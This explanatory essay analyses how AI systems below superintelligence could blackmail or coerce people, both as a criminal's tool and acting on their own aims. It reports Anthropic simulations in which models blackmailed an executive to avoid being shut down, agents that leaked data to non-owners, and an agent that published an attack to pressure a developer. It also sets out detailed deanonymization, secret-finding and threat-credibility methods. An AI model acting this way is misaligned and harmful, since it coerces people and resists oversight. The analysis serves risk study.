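# Blackmail and coercion by AI systems below superintelligence

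## What AI blackmail is and why it is treated as a separate danger

AI blackmail is the use of an artificial intelligence system to find out what people want to keep hidden and to make them obey by threatening to reveal it. The blackmailer may be a criminal, a company or a state using an AI system, or an AI system pursuing its own aim. Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, often mention blackmail only as one item in a list of things a hostile system might do.

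AI blackmail is treated as a separate danger because of the claim that an AI does not have to out-think humanity to do it great harm. On this view, the AI only has to threaten many people, including some in important positions, with what it knows about them, and enough of them have to give in.

This departs from the older picture of AI catastrophe, which depends on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined such a system inventing weapons, breaking into software all over the world and planning better than any human opponent. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an early statement of the other view, assumes only that AI systems can do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer. Its argument rests on how many of them there could be. Training such a system would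 take far more computing power than running it, so the computers used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. To be safe from shutdown, the copies would need servers and property under their own control. One way to get these is to recruit people through deception, sincere promises of good treatment later, or blackmail and other threats. The essay's examples of people who might cooperate under threat include political leaders and the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs.

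The essay includes little else about blackmail. It does not explain why anyone would believe the threats or give in to them, and it assumes that the copies coordinate against humans. But the blackmail part of the argument requires much less than the whole argument does, because threatening a few thousand people would not take hundreds of millions of copies.

Blackmail takes labour, because someone has to find each secret, judge who would mind its release, contact the victim and deal with the answer. *Industrial Scale Blackmail Thanks to Agentic AI* (Stevens, 2026) suggests that a human blackmailer can manage a handful of victims, while a cluster of AI systems could manage thousands. That figure is a guess from an opinion column, but it is hard to dispute that AI could increase the number of victims, since software that can do one skilled person's work can do it many times over in parallel.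 It is much less clear whether a thousand times as many threats would produce a thousand times as much compliance.

### Coercion and its neighbours

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Blackmail is coercion in which the threat is to reveal damaging information. In everyday speech, extortion means getting money or some other benefit by any kind of threat, so most blackmail for money is also extortion. To see how these differ from other ways of influencing people, suppose that a night guard holds the key to a pharmacy's storeroom and a stranger wants something from the guard.

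| Method | What the stranger does |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives the guard an honest reason to open the door: a patient urgently needs a medicine that is inside |
| Deception | Puts on a delivery firm's uniform, so that the guard opens the door to the wrong person |
| Physical force | Pulls the key out of the guard's hand |
| Coercion | Threatens to get the guard's brother sacked unless the door opens |
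| Extortion | Demands a weekly payment and threatens to smash the guard's car if it does not come |
| Blackmail | Threatens to tell the employer about a conviction that the guard concealed, unless the door opens |

The methods mix in practice. A stranger who only pretends to know about the conviction is deceiving and coercing at once.

A guard who has been persuaded agrees with what he is doing, and a guard who is fooled by a fake uniform doesn't know that anything is wrong. A blackmailed guard knows what is going on and hates it. Coercion is weaker for this reason, since he has a motive to go to the police and may stop obeying once the threat no longer works. It still appeals to an attacker without a body, who can send a threat by email but would need a person or machine on the scene to use force.

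An AI of limited ability could also use persuasion, which worries some writers more than blackmail does. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a forum post whose author calls its conclusions very uncertain, describes an AI that understands history, power and human psychology in detail but considers seizing infrastructure directly too hard or too risky. Instead, it gains power by aligning a society's values with its own. This kind of persuasion has to work on a large public, while blackmail can succeed with a few insiders, i.e. people with authorised access to the system, institution or decision that the attacker wants to influence.

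Legal scholars have long struggled to explain what is wrong with blackmail. *Blackmail* (Berman, 2011) starts from the usual rule that a threat is permissible if the threatened act is. Someone who threatens to do a permissible thing is bargaining, like a seller who will keep the goods unless the buyer pays, and someone who threatens to do an impermissible thing is committing extortion. (This is narrower than the everyday meaning of extortion.) Blackmail breaks the rule. An acquaintance who learns that a man is cheating on his wife may lawfully tell her, and may lawfully ask the man for money, but commits a crime by threatening to tell her unless he pays $10,000. Once the man has paid, the deal even looks like an ordinary sale of silence. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) describes a clash between popular intuition, which condemns the threat, and reasoned reflection,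 which suggests that nothing is wrong with it. Berman's solution treats blackmail as a form of coercion, a wrong that can undermine the consent of the person who pays. The puzzle matters less for AI than it might seem, because an AI could well threaten to publish stolen messages, and where publishing them is itself a crime, the threat is plain extortion under Berman's scheme. The label changes little for the person under threat, so it is simplest to define blackmail by the content of the threat, whether or not the disclosure would be lawful.

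### What kind of AI

The claim concerns early advanced AI, meaning systems that can do long tasks on their own about as well as skilled people but are not far better than them in every field. The boundary is rough because a system might be better than any human at reading a million documents and still be bad at predicting how a frightened stranger will react. The argument about timing depends on this unevenness, since the abilities that blackmail requires might or might not arrive before the rest.

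An agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and acts over many steps without a person approving each one. The same model can run both a chatbot and an agent. The chatbot answers whoever is typing, while the agent can search, write to someone, wait for the reply and carry on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. It also borrows the term "principal" for the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts.

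### Two attackers

In one version of the danger, someone wants the blackmail to happen and uses AI to help carry it out. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), which systematically assesses particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe, lists blackmail among the harms of misuse by malicious people. AI-assisted hacking could expose personal information. AI can also infer facts that nobody has disclosed, such as a person's mental health from their social media posts, and it makes surveillance cheap enough to be worth doing on a large scale. Bales assumes that humans and their institutions keep power, and he sets aside AI agents with insatiable goals. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks of general-purpose AI, makes a similar distinction. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks,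 and Safeguards*, the 2026 edition puts blackmail and extortion under malicious use, along with scams and fraud. Malfunctions, in which a system fails or operates outside its intended limits, are a separate category.

In the other version, the AI acts on its own aims and no principal has asked for blackmail. Cold Takes assumes this kind of attacker. So do Anthropic's laboratory tests, discussed by LawAI among others. The AI company put models into simulated firms, and some of them resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for an AI agent choosing harmful acts against its operator in pursuit of a goal. Some cases fall between the two versions, such as when a company tells an agent to win a contract whatever it takes and the agent itself chooses blackmail as the method.

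Some of the analysis is the same whether an AI blackmails someone for its own aims or a criminal uses an AI to do it. The secret is equally embarrassing, and the target has to weigh its exposure against the demand. The cases differ first in motive. For an AI acting on its own aims, we need evidence that AI systems choose coercion at all, and that they do so outside tests. A criminal's motive is already clear, so the important questions are whether the model refuses to help and how easily the criminal can get around a refusal.

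Access also differs. An agent inside a company may be able to read the company's email because its operator set it up that way, while a criminal usually has to steal or buy data, and a state may already hold a great deal. The attackers also face different risks from exposure, meaning discovery of the campaign by someone able to act against it. Police can arrest a criminal, whereas an operator who catches a misbehaving AI can shut it down, and its developer may withdraw the same model everywhere. Most criminals want money from their victims, while an AI with aims of its own might want computing power or to stay in operation. A human attacker can also do by hand whatever the AI does badly, so the human-directed version should need less capable AI and could come sooner.

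### How Hammond and colleagues classify it

Most of these sources mention blackmail while discussing other topics, but Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, give coercion and extortion their own entry. Their taxonomy covers the dangers that arise when many AI agents interact with each other and with people. It divides failures into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not. It lists coercion and extortion under conflict, along with military uses of AI and the overuse of shared resources.

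The targets may be human, as when an attacker threatens to reveal private information that AI surveillance tools have extracted. They may also be AI systems working for humans, which an attacker could hack to limit their resources. Hammond and colleagues warn that this kind of conflict could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect if the ability to attack computer systems grows faster than the ability to defend them. Blackmail fits a little awkwardly under their definition of conflict, which is any outcome that could be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off. A threat that the attacker carries out after a refusal usually qualifies, since the victim is harmed and the attacker gains nothing. A threat that works may not qualify, because once the victim has paid, neither side can gain except at the other's expense.

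Hammond and colleagues return to coercion when they discuss commitment, which means binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. Commitments let strangers trust each other, and for the same reason they make threats believable. For example, ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, is more effective if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the data. They list automated blackmail campaigns as one malicious use of commitments, and suggest that rules and technical infrastructure limiting where and how agents operate could prevent the worst of these uses. Commitment can also protect the target, as when a government refuses to negotiate with terrorists.

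These arguments rest on game theory and analogy. None of the report's thirteen case studies deals with the blackmail of a person. The closest covers deterrence between states through the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for guaranteeing nuclear retaliation even if the leadership could no longer order it. Hammond and colleagues also exclude risks that a single AI system would pose in much the same way, so one AI threatening one employee is at the edge of their scope. Their report is good evidence that specialists take AI coercion seriously as a category, but it is weak evidence about how likely such coercion is.

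### The links of the chain

A campaign is the coercion of many people by one attacker towards one aim. To judge how likely one is to succeed, it helps to take it apart into the things that have to go right, in order:

1. Access to data. The attacker gets hold of messages, files or records about a large number of people.
2. Finding leverage. Somewhere in the data is information about a person whose release would cost that person enough to influence what they do.
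3. A credible threat. Credibility is how likely the target thinks it is that the attacker will carry out the threat after a refusal.
4. Compliance. The target does what the attacker demands. The share of threatened people who do so is the compliance rate.
5. Use of the compliance. The attacker turns what these people have done into the result it was after, which for anything larger than money usually means that some of them are insiders.
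6. Avoiding exposure. The campaign stays hidden from anyone able to act against it for as long as the other steps take.

The campaign fails if any link breaks. An attacker with excellent data but no believable threat can't coerce anyone, and one with a thousand obedient people gains little if those people control nothing important. Even when each link is likely to hold, the whole chain may be likely to fail. For illustration, if each of the six links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 26% of the time.

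A blackmailer who threatens thousands of people can succeed even if most of them refuse, as long as the right people give in. But each additional target also increases the risk of exposure, because any of them might report the threat, and one report to the right place could end the whole campaign.

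## How an AI could obtain personal data and find secrets in it

The first two steps in blackmail are getting access to personal data and finding leverage in it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and most agents, have made the second step much easier, and researchers have measured this fairly well. How much private data an AI could get is harder to estimate, because it depends on what people hand over, what thieves steal and who controls the AI.

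### Public facts and private ones

An early objection to the idea that AI could blackmail people was that language models have only public information. *Creating unrestricted AI Agents with Command R+* (Lermen, 2024) described an agent called Commander, which ran on a Cohere model and attempted harmful tasks, including blackmail. Owen Henahan, commenting on the post, doubted that this kind of blackmail would work, because victims fear the exposure of something that is not generally known, and a model that has collected public knowledge has no such information. To learn hidden facts, the agent would have to find the right people and bribe or threaten them, which would take a lot of time and resources. Henahan expected harassment to be easier, since vague death threats require almost no knowledge of the target.

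Lermen replied that an agent could guess, and that if it approached enough people, one of them might have done what it hinted at. But he conceded that Commander would probably fail without a human's help, because the target would ask questions.

Henahan's objection still holds for an agent that has only a search engine. Many agents now have access to much more, because they need it to do useful office work. Anthropic points out that people often give agents access to large amounts of information on their computers. In one of the company's simulations, a Claude model controlled an email account that contained all of a fictional firm's mail. By reading it, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The test shows that a model with access to such information can recognise leverage when it finds it. Because the mail was invented,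 the test doesn't measure how common such secrets are.

Henahan accepted that public information can do damage too. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a software developer describes rejecting code from an agent whose owner was unknown. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack to shame the developer into accepting the code. This was pressure but not blackmail, because the agent published the attack straight away.

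### Where the data is

The main sources differ in how much they reveal about each person and in what keeps an AI out.

| Source | Who holds it | How much there is | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes and files | The user or employer, and the company that stores them | Often years of messages and documents per person | A login, or the user's decision to connect an assistant |
| Chat histories | The AI company and the user | Whatever the user has told a chatbot | A login, and the company's internal controls |
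| Breached databases | The thieves and anyone who gets a copy from them | Sometimes millions of people, usually with little about each | Finding or buying a copy |
| Compromised devices | The owner and, after a break-in, the attacker | Messages, photos, documents and open accounts | Security software and updates |
| Data brokers, i.e. companies that collect and sell personal data | The brokers and their customers | Addresses, purchases or movements of large populations | The price, checks on buyers, and privacy law in some countries |
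| Public posts | Anyone who can open the page | From one comment to thousands per person | Pseudonyms and limits on bulk downloading |
| Confided secrets | Whoever controls the account at the other end | Only what the person reveals | The person's caution |

An AI acting on its own aims could obtain personal data most easily as an assistant that somebody has connected to their email. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that can run on the user's own computer and take tasks through messaging apps, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68*. But a personal assistant usually sees only one person's data. To threaten thousands of people, an AI would need either access to a whole organisation's mail or many copies of a model that pool what they have read, and somebody might notice the pooling.

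Outsiders can sometimes also obtain the data through the assistant. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira reports a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, file systems and lasting memory. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information. The exercise was exploratory and produced eleven case studies, so it doesn't show how often a typical assistant would do this.

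People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and troubles at work, so chat histories may contain more secrets per page than email does. A model talking to one user does not normally have access to other users' chats. An attacker who wanted histories in bulk would have to break into the AI company or find an insider there. Taking over one user's account is easier but exposes only that user's history.

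Breached databases and data brokers cover far more people than any mailbox, but in much less depth. A single line can be enough for blackmail, such as a name on an addiction clinic's patient list, and criminals have extorted people with stolen records before. Brokers' records may come without names, but this protects people less than it seems to. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. In a set of mobile-phone records, four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people. This kind of matching works without a language model, but language models can also use unstructured text, like emails and forum posts.

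A compromised phone or laptop is probably the richest source of personal data, since the owner is often still logged in to other accounts on it. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the login cookies of a Facebook test account. The model read the account's conversations, viewed its images and sent a message. One break-in can therefore expose data that was never on the device. Breaking in takes a separate skill, which a criminal who uses AI to read the data may already have.

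AI can also infer facts that people never stated, as Bales argued about mental health. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating agents that extracted sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy. An inferred secret gives an attacker less leverage than a document does, because the attacker can publish only a guess.

Finally, an attacker can get people to create new secrets. Henahan considered this much more dangerous than Commander's blackmail, and already possible in 2024. A chatbot posing as a romantic partner could persuade several people at once to send compromising pictures, and alert a human organiser when a conversation reached a sensitive point. This avoids the need for access to existing private data, but it takes time and works only on people who answer.

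### Putting names to pseudonymous accounts

Many people write things under a pseudonym that they would never write under their own name. Anyone can read the posts, but the writer's identity is secret. The time it took to identify these writers protected most of them. A skilled investigator could often have done it, but the work took hours, so nobody did it without a special reason. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models remove this protection.

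Researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities could be checked because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, and an agent with web search then tried to work out who each person was. It identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25% and 52% of the people, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were right.

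The researchers also tested the agent on interviews that had really been anonymized. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect the participants. The agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews that discussed their past research. It named eleven people, and the researchers judged nine of these correct, but they had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain.

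For larger numbers of accounts, Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline with four stages. A language model first summarises what each account reveals about its owner. The pipeline then compares numerical representations of these summaries to produce a shortlist of the most similar candidates. Next, a model reasons about the shortlist and picks the likeliest match. Finally, the pipeline gives each match a confidence score and drops the doubtful ones, which lets the attacker trade recall (the share of findable people whom the attacker finds) against precision (the share of the attacker's answers that are right).

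The researchers tested the pipeline on 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The pipeline found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision, while an older technique that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviewers found 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the reasoning stage, without which the pipeline found 4.4%. The share of matches found falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. By extending this trend, the researchers estimate that the pipeline would still find about 45% of matches at 90% precision among a million candidates, though an extrapolation this long has a wide margin of error.

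These figures probably overstate how well the method works, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying hard to hide, and even after a model has removed the obvious clues, their posts may reveal more than those of someone with a secret. Another test by the researchers suggests how much the amount people reveal could matter. They separated Reddit users' activity on a general film forum from their activity on smaller specialist ones, and tried to match the two using only the films that people discussed. At 90% precision they matched 48.1% of users who had mentioned at least ten films in both places, but only 3.1% of those who had mentioned one. Someone who makes a single confession from a new account and never returns is therefore much safer than someone who has posted under the same name for ten years.

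Websites can make the attack harder by limiting how fast anyone can download posts and blocking bulk exports. Lermen and colleagues are more pessimistic about AI companies stopping it, because summarising a profile, searching a collection and ranking results each look like ordinary work.

### Breadth and depth

Once an attacker has private data, somebody has to read it to find the secrets. Thieves have rarely done this because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, attackers have had to choose between depth, putting great effort into one valuable target such as a bank, and breadth, doing the same simple thing to a huge number of people. Ransomware is a broad attack, since nearly everyone wants their files back. Some newer ransomware attackers also threaten to leak the files, but they use crude methods to choose what to release and may threaten to dump gigabytes of possibly sensitive data. The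 computer may well contain something the owner would pay far more to protect, but searching every machine by hand would cost too much.

Carlini and colleagues express the economics of an attack for money in a simple formula:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a weakness and building an attack on it

An attacker has to pay for reading each new victim's files, which reduces the profit per victim. Suppose, for illustration, that a break-in costs $50,000 and reaches 10,000 computers, or $5 per computer. If a human reader costs another $200 per computer, the attack makes money only when the average victim brings in more than $205. If a language model does the reading for $5, the average victim has to bring in only a little more than $10. A cheap model that reads well enough would therefore let an attacker search each victim's files closely across thousands of computers,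 even if it were no better than a skilled human at anything.

The formula fits a criminal who wants money better than it fits an AI that wants access or influence, because most victims would be worth nothing to the AI and a few would be worth a great deal. The AI might reasonably spend hundreds of dollars reading the mail of each person in a key position and ignore everyone else. Being able to read mail cheaply would still help it identify those people.

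### What the models found

Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers first looked for secrets with a recognisable form, such as passwords and credit card numbers. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords with just under 70% precision, while a language model found over 600 with above 95% precision. Scanning the whole collection cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and about $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models. The model also worked better in other languages. In a translated sample of the messages, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, while the model's count varied by no more than 6% between languages.

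Blackmail usually depends on understanding people, so the researchers sorted the messages into 150 overlapping sets, one for each employee, and gave each set to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it only to describe everyone the employee exchanged emails with. For one employee, an options trader, the model described a wife with whom he discussed groceries and errands, and a colleague with whom he exchanged flirtatious emails and met in secret. It concluded that he was having an affair, which the researchers confirm was correct. The model could combine small clues from the whole correspondence, so no single email had to reveal the affair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that could do this reliably, and running it on the full collection would cost several thousand dollars.

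The same approach worked on other kinds of data, with mixed results:

- Audio. Gemini processed 680 recordings of Enron phone calls and meetings, about 23 hours in all, for no more than $15. It identified three discussions that clearly incriminated the company, including one in which the speakers seemed to be inventing a reason to shut down a power plant.
- Personal photos. An open model examined 540 pictures that one of the researchers had taken with a phone during 2024, and Claude summarised the results. They included relatives' identities, dates of birth and addresses, the researcher's travels, and medical information from a scanned invoice.
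- Scanned documents. In 83,741 pages about the assassination of President Kennedy, a model reported 767 social security numbers, of which 708 were genuine. Conventional tools found 142. The model refused to transcribe 1,067 of the images.
- Web images. A model searched a million random pictures from the web and flagged 210 as financially sensitive. Only 12 of them really were.

Carlini and colleagues warn against reading too much into the number of secrets found. The Enron emails are more than twenty years old, and people send fewer passwords by email now. The comparison between the model and older tools is more reliable than the count. The affair the model found is a single success, and the researchers do not report how many affairs it missed. Nobody has a full list of the secrets in the collection to check the results against.

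### What it costs to read one person

If "several thousand dollars" means $3,000 to $6,000, the search for relationships cost $20 to $40 per employee in 2025. The average employee had about 3,300 messages, so the search cost roughly a cent per message. A person who spent thirty seconds on each message would need more than 27 hours per employee. The search for passwords, which a weaker model could do, cost between 40 and 67 cents per employee.

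Prices have fallen since then. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, found that the price of reaching a given score on six tests of ability fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $6.00 per million tokens (the fragments of words in which AI companies measure text) when it came out in June 2024. By February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash could beat its score on a test of PhD-level science questions for $0.18 per million, 33 times cheaper. But three months later, Carlini and colleagues reported that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably spot the affair, so a model that matches another at science questions may still be worse at detecting affairs.

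Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole test instead of the price per token. This matters because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, which use many more tokens. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold per year. At that rate, a mailbox that cost $20 to $40 to read in May 2025 would have cost $2 to $8 a year later. This assumes that the trend continued for six months after the data ended, and that reading mail became cheaper as fast as answering test questions did. List prices have at least moved in the same direction. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median input price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or nearly 4-fold per year.

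Reading a thousand mailboxes of Enron size, at $2 to $8 each, would cost $2,000 to $8,000. Reading a million would cost $2 million to $8 million, which is too much for most criminals but not for a state. A mailbox with ten times as many messages would cost about ten times as much. An attacker could reduce the cost by using a cheap model to discard dull messages and a better, more expensive one only on those that looked promising. Lermen and colleagues used a cheap model in much the same way to narrow down their candidates.

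The saving applies only if the attacker is content with a fixed level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the newest, most capable models rose 3-fold to 18-fold per year. Reading won't become cheap if finding subtle secrets always takes the best model available, but it probably doesn't, since a model from 2024 could already find the affair.

Attackers can run a model themselves instead of buying this service from an AI company, which might refuse or report them. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less. Someone with stolen mail could have such a model read it at home, where no company could see what the model was doing. Anyone could already download the model that looked through the researcher's photos.

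### How common usable secrets are

Carlini (2025) argues in *Are large language models worth it?*, an essay based on a conference talk, that every person very likely has some secret an attacker could use, even though any particular one, such as an affair, a lie on a CV or cheating in an exam, is unlikely. He thinks malware with a language model could very likely find that secret on the person's computer, and adds that recent malware has begun to do this.

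The reasoning is sound in principle, because most people could have at least one secret even if each kind of secret is rare. If there were fifty kinds of secret, each true of 5% of people and independent of the rest, about 92% of people would have at least one. However, these numbers are invented, and Carlini does not provide measured ones.

The Enron result can't settle whether Carlini's claim is right or most people have little to hide. The model found one affair in 150 mailboxes, which is well below "nearly everyone". But even if the employees had been a random sample, one case would fit a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 27, at 95% confidence. More importantly, the model looked only at work email and described relationships. It had no access to home computers, text messages or medical bills, and nobody had asked it to list everything embarrassing. Most affairs leave no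 trace in office mail, and a lie on a CV would hardly ever show up there.

The photos are slight evidence the other way, since the one person whose pictures the researchers examined had sensitive medical information among them. But sensitive information isn't always useful for coercion. Most people would rather keep a medical invoice private, though few would commit a crime to do so. Carlini and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say a model has to look for information that is sensitive and that the person would not want revealed. Even information that meets both conditions may not be enough to make the person obey.

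How many people have a usable secret therefore depends on the demand. Someone might pay $200 to hide an old lie about a degree but refuse to sabotage their employer over it. It is quite plausible that nearly everyone has something they would pay a little to hide. But a campaign that asks insiders to do serious harm depends on the fraction of those insiders with a secret bad enough to outweigh the consequences of obeying. None of these experiments measured that fraction, which could be a few per cent or much more.

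### False alarms

Real secrets were rare among the web images, which led to many false alarms. Of the 210 pictures that the model flagged as financial, 187 were harmless, many of them stock photos or mock credit cards, and only 12 contained truly sensitive information, a precision of about 6%. Still, it was impressive that the model cut a million pictures down to 210.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this effect in their own setting, where the attacker tries to match accounts and some accounts have no match at all:

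precision = pT / (pT + pW + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of accounts that have a match. Of those accounts, the attacker matches a share T to the right person and a share W to the wrong one. F is the share of accounts without a match for which the attacker names somebody anyway. When p is small, most accounts have no match, so even a low F greatly lowers the precision. The attacker can raise it by naming someone only when very confident. The researchers estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method could still find 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

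A model that searches mailboxes for secrets can make false alarms fairly rare by checking its findings a second time, though it will miss some real secrets. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 mailboxes contain evidence of an affair, and that the model finds 90% of the real cases but wrongly reports an affair in 1% of the other mailboxes. It will report 900 real affairs and 990 false ones. If a second, more careful check keeps 90% of the real cases and removes 95% of the false ones, 810 real cases and about 50 false ones remain. The second check takes little computation because it covers fewer than 2,000 mailboxes.

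Carlini and colleagues don't regard such errors as much of an obstacle. If a language model's "hallucinations", or claims with no basis, spoil 10% of attempts, the attacker only loses 10% of the value. This is reasonable for a thief who tries stolen passwords, since a wrong one simply doesn't work, but a mistake can hurt a blackmailer more. Someone accused of an affair that never happened has less to fear from disclosure and can go to the police without embarrassment. Errors also compound when an attacker has to get several things right. If 90% of the names behind a set of pseudonymous accounts are correct, and 90% of the secrets are too, only about 81% of the threats will reach the right person with a true accusation, and the rest will go to people who know that the attacker has got something wrong.

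## What makes a threat work

A true accusation sent to the right person works as a threat only if the target believes that the attacker will disclose the secret after a refusal, and that obeying will help to keep it hidden. Much of the theory about when people believe such threats and assurances comes from economists who studied nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, treats blackmail and deterrence as the same art of influencing people's choices through threats. In his model the target can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the answer or punish it.

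### The target's choice

Consider a target who coolly weighs costs. Let L be the loss from disclosure, q the chance of disclosure after a refusal, p the chance of disclosure even after the target obeys, and D the cost of doing what the attacker demands. Refusing costs q × L on average. Obeying costs D, plus a remaining risk worth p × L. The target does better by obeying when D + pL is less than qL, or in other words when

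D < (q − p) × L

Suppose that disclosure would cost the target $50,000, and that the target puts its chance at 50% after a refusal and 30% after payment. The most this target would pay is (0.5 − 0.3) × $50,000 = $10,000. Other beliefs give other ceilings for the same secret:

| Chance of disclosure after refusing (q) | Chance of disclosure after obeying (p) | Most the target would pay |
|---|---|---|
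| 50% | 30% | $10,000 |
| 50% | 10% | $20,000 |
| 90% | 30% | $30,000 |
| 90% | 70% | $10,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $0 |

A ruthless attacker whom nobody trusts can therefore do no better than a hesitant one. If p equals q, the secret is just as likely to come out if the target obeys as if the target refuses, so the target refuses, however damaging the secret is.

These probabilities are the target's beliefs, and "credibility" here means q. A bluff can therefore succeed, and a threat the attacker would certainly carry out can fail because the target doesn't believe it. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art beyond the scope of logic, because the payoffs and risks are subjective.

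D, the cost of complying, includes much more than money. Suppose that losing his job would cost the night guard with the concealed conviction $50,000. If he thinks that opening the storeroom carries a 30% chance of a prison sentence, which he would pay $200,000 to avoid, complying costs him $60,000, plus any guilt about the theft. He should refuse even if he is certain that the attacker will expose him if he refuses and stay silent if he complies. He might easily have paid $5,000 to keep the same secret.

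The ceiling also falls if other people hold the secret, as they may when it comes from a breached database. If there is a 40% chance that someone else will disclose it, the attacker's silence matters only in the remaining 60% of cases, and the $10,000 ceiling drops to $6,000.

### Why carry out a threat that has failed?

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions that make extortion feasible, gives an example in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Bob would much rather lose $1,000 than everything. But once he has refused, pressing the button would only lose Alice $500, so she has no reason to do it. If Bob realizes this, he has no reason to pay.

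Most blackmailers have little reason to carry out their threat once the victim refuses. As a reader of the blog worldspiritsockpuppet points out, disclosure at that point earns no money, gives up the only hold over the victim and still risks prosecution. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach the same conclusion in a formal model, where a threat can't extract any money if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off and the threatener can't commit to doing so.

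So the attacker has to change its own incentives, or seem to. Ellsberg lists four ways to do this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. (Being irrational also works. Ellsberg's example is Hitler.)

The economist Schelling had already described several such devices in *An Essay on Bargaining*. One is to hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing by doing so. Another is to split one large threat into a series of small ones, so that the threatener can carry out the first to show that it means the rest. For a blackmailer, this would mean disclosing something minor first, which uses up some of the leverage and gives the target evidence to show the police. Schelling also noticed that a threatener has good reason to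 want to be unable to back down, since a target who knows that the threat will be carried out will rarely refuse. But any loophole that the target can see weakens the threat.

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) is a mathematical study of conditional commitments, in which a player fixes in advance how it will respond to each move the other might make. In one two-player game, each player gets 2 if both simply follow their interests. If the second player can commit to punishing one of the first player's moves, the first player gets 0 by making that move and 1 by avoiding it. The first player therefore avoids it, and the second player gets 3. The second player never has to carry out the punishment, which would also leave it with 0.

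Harrenstein and colleagues analyse an extortion as exactly one promise combined with a number of threats. They prove that with two players and conditional commitments, it never hurts to commit first. With three or more players, committing first sometimes hurts, so the result may not carry over to a campaign that involves many targets, police and employers. They also assume that commitments are binding and that the other player knows about them. A blackmailer has to make its commitments binding and known to the target, usually without a court or contract to help.

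### Reputation among many targets

Carrying out a failed threat makes more sense if other targets will hear about it. Schelling explained that a threatener who gains nothing from the case at hand can still point to the long-run value of carrying out the threat, which makes its later threats more believable. Suppose that disclosing one secret costs an attacker $2,000 in work and added risk. The attacker loses that amount if nobody else hears about the disclosure. But if 500 other targets hear about it, and one in a hundred of them therefore pays $1,000 that they would otherwise have refused, the attacker receives $5,000, for a net gain of $3,000.

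Apart from having more chances to succeed, the main advantage a large campaign has over a single blackmailer is that it can expose one target who refuses in order to frighten the others. This works only if the others learn that the disclosure followed a refusal. Otherwise it looks like any other leak, so the attacker has to claim it, and everyone who hears the claim learns that a campaign is under way. The police can then look for a common source, employers can warn their staff, and targets who thought they were alone can find each other. A thief who wants quick payments might accept this. An attacker that needs insiders to act quietly over several months can't reveal the campaign, so it loses most of the benefit of threatening many people.

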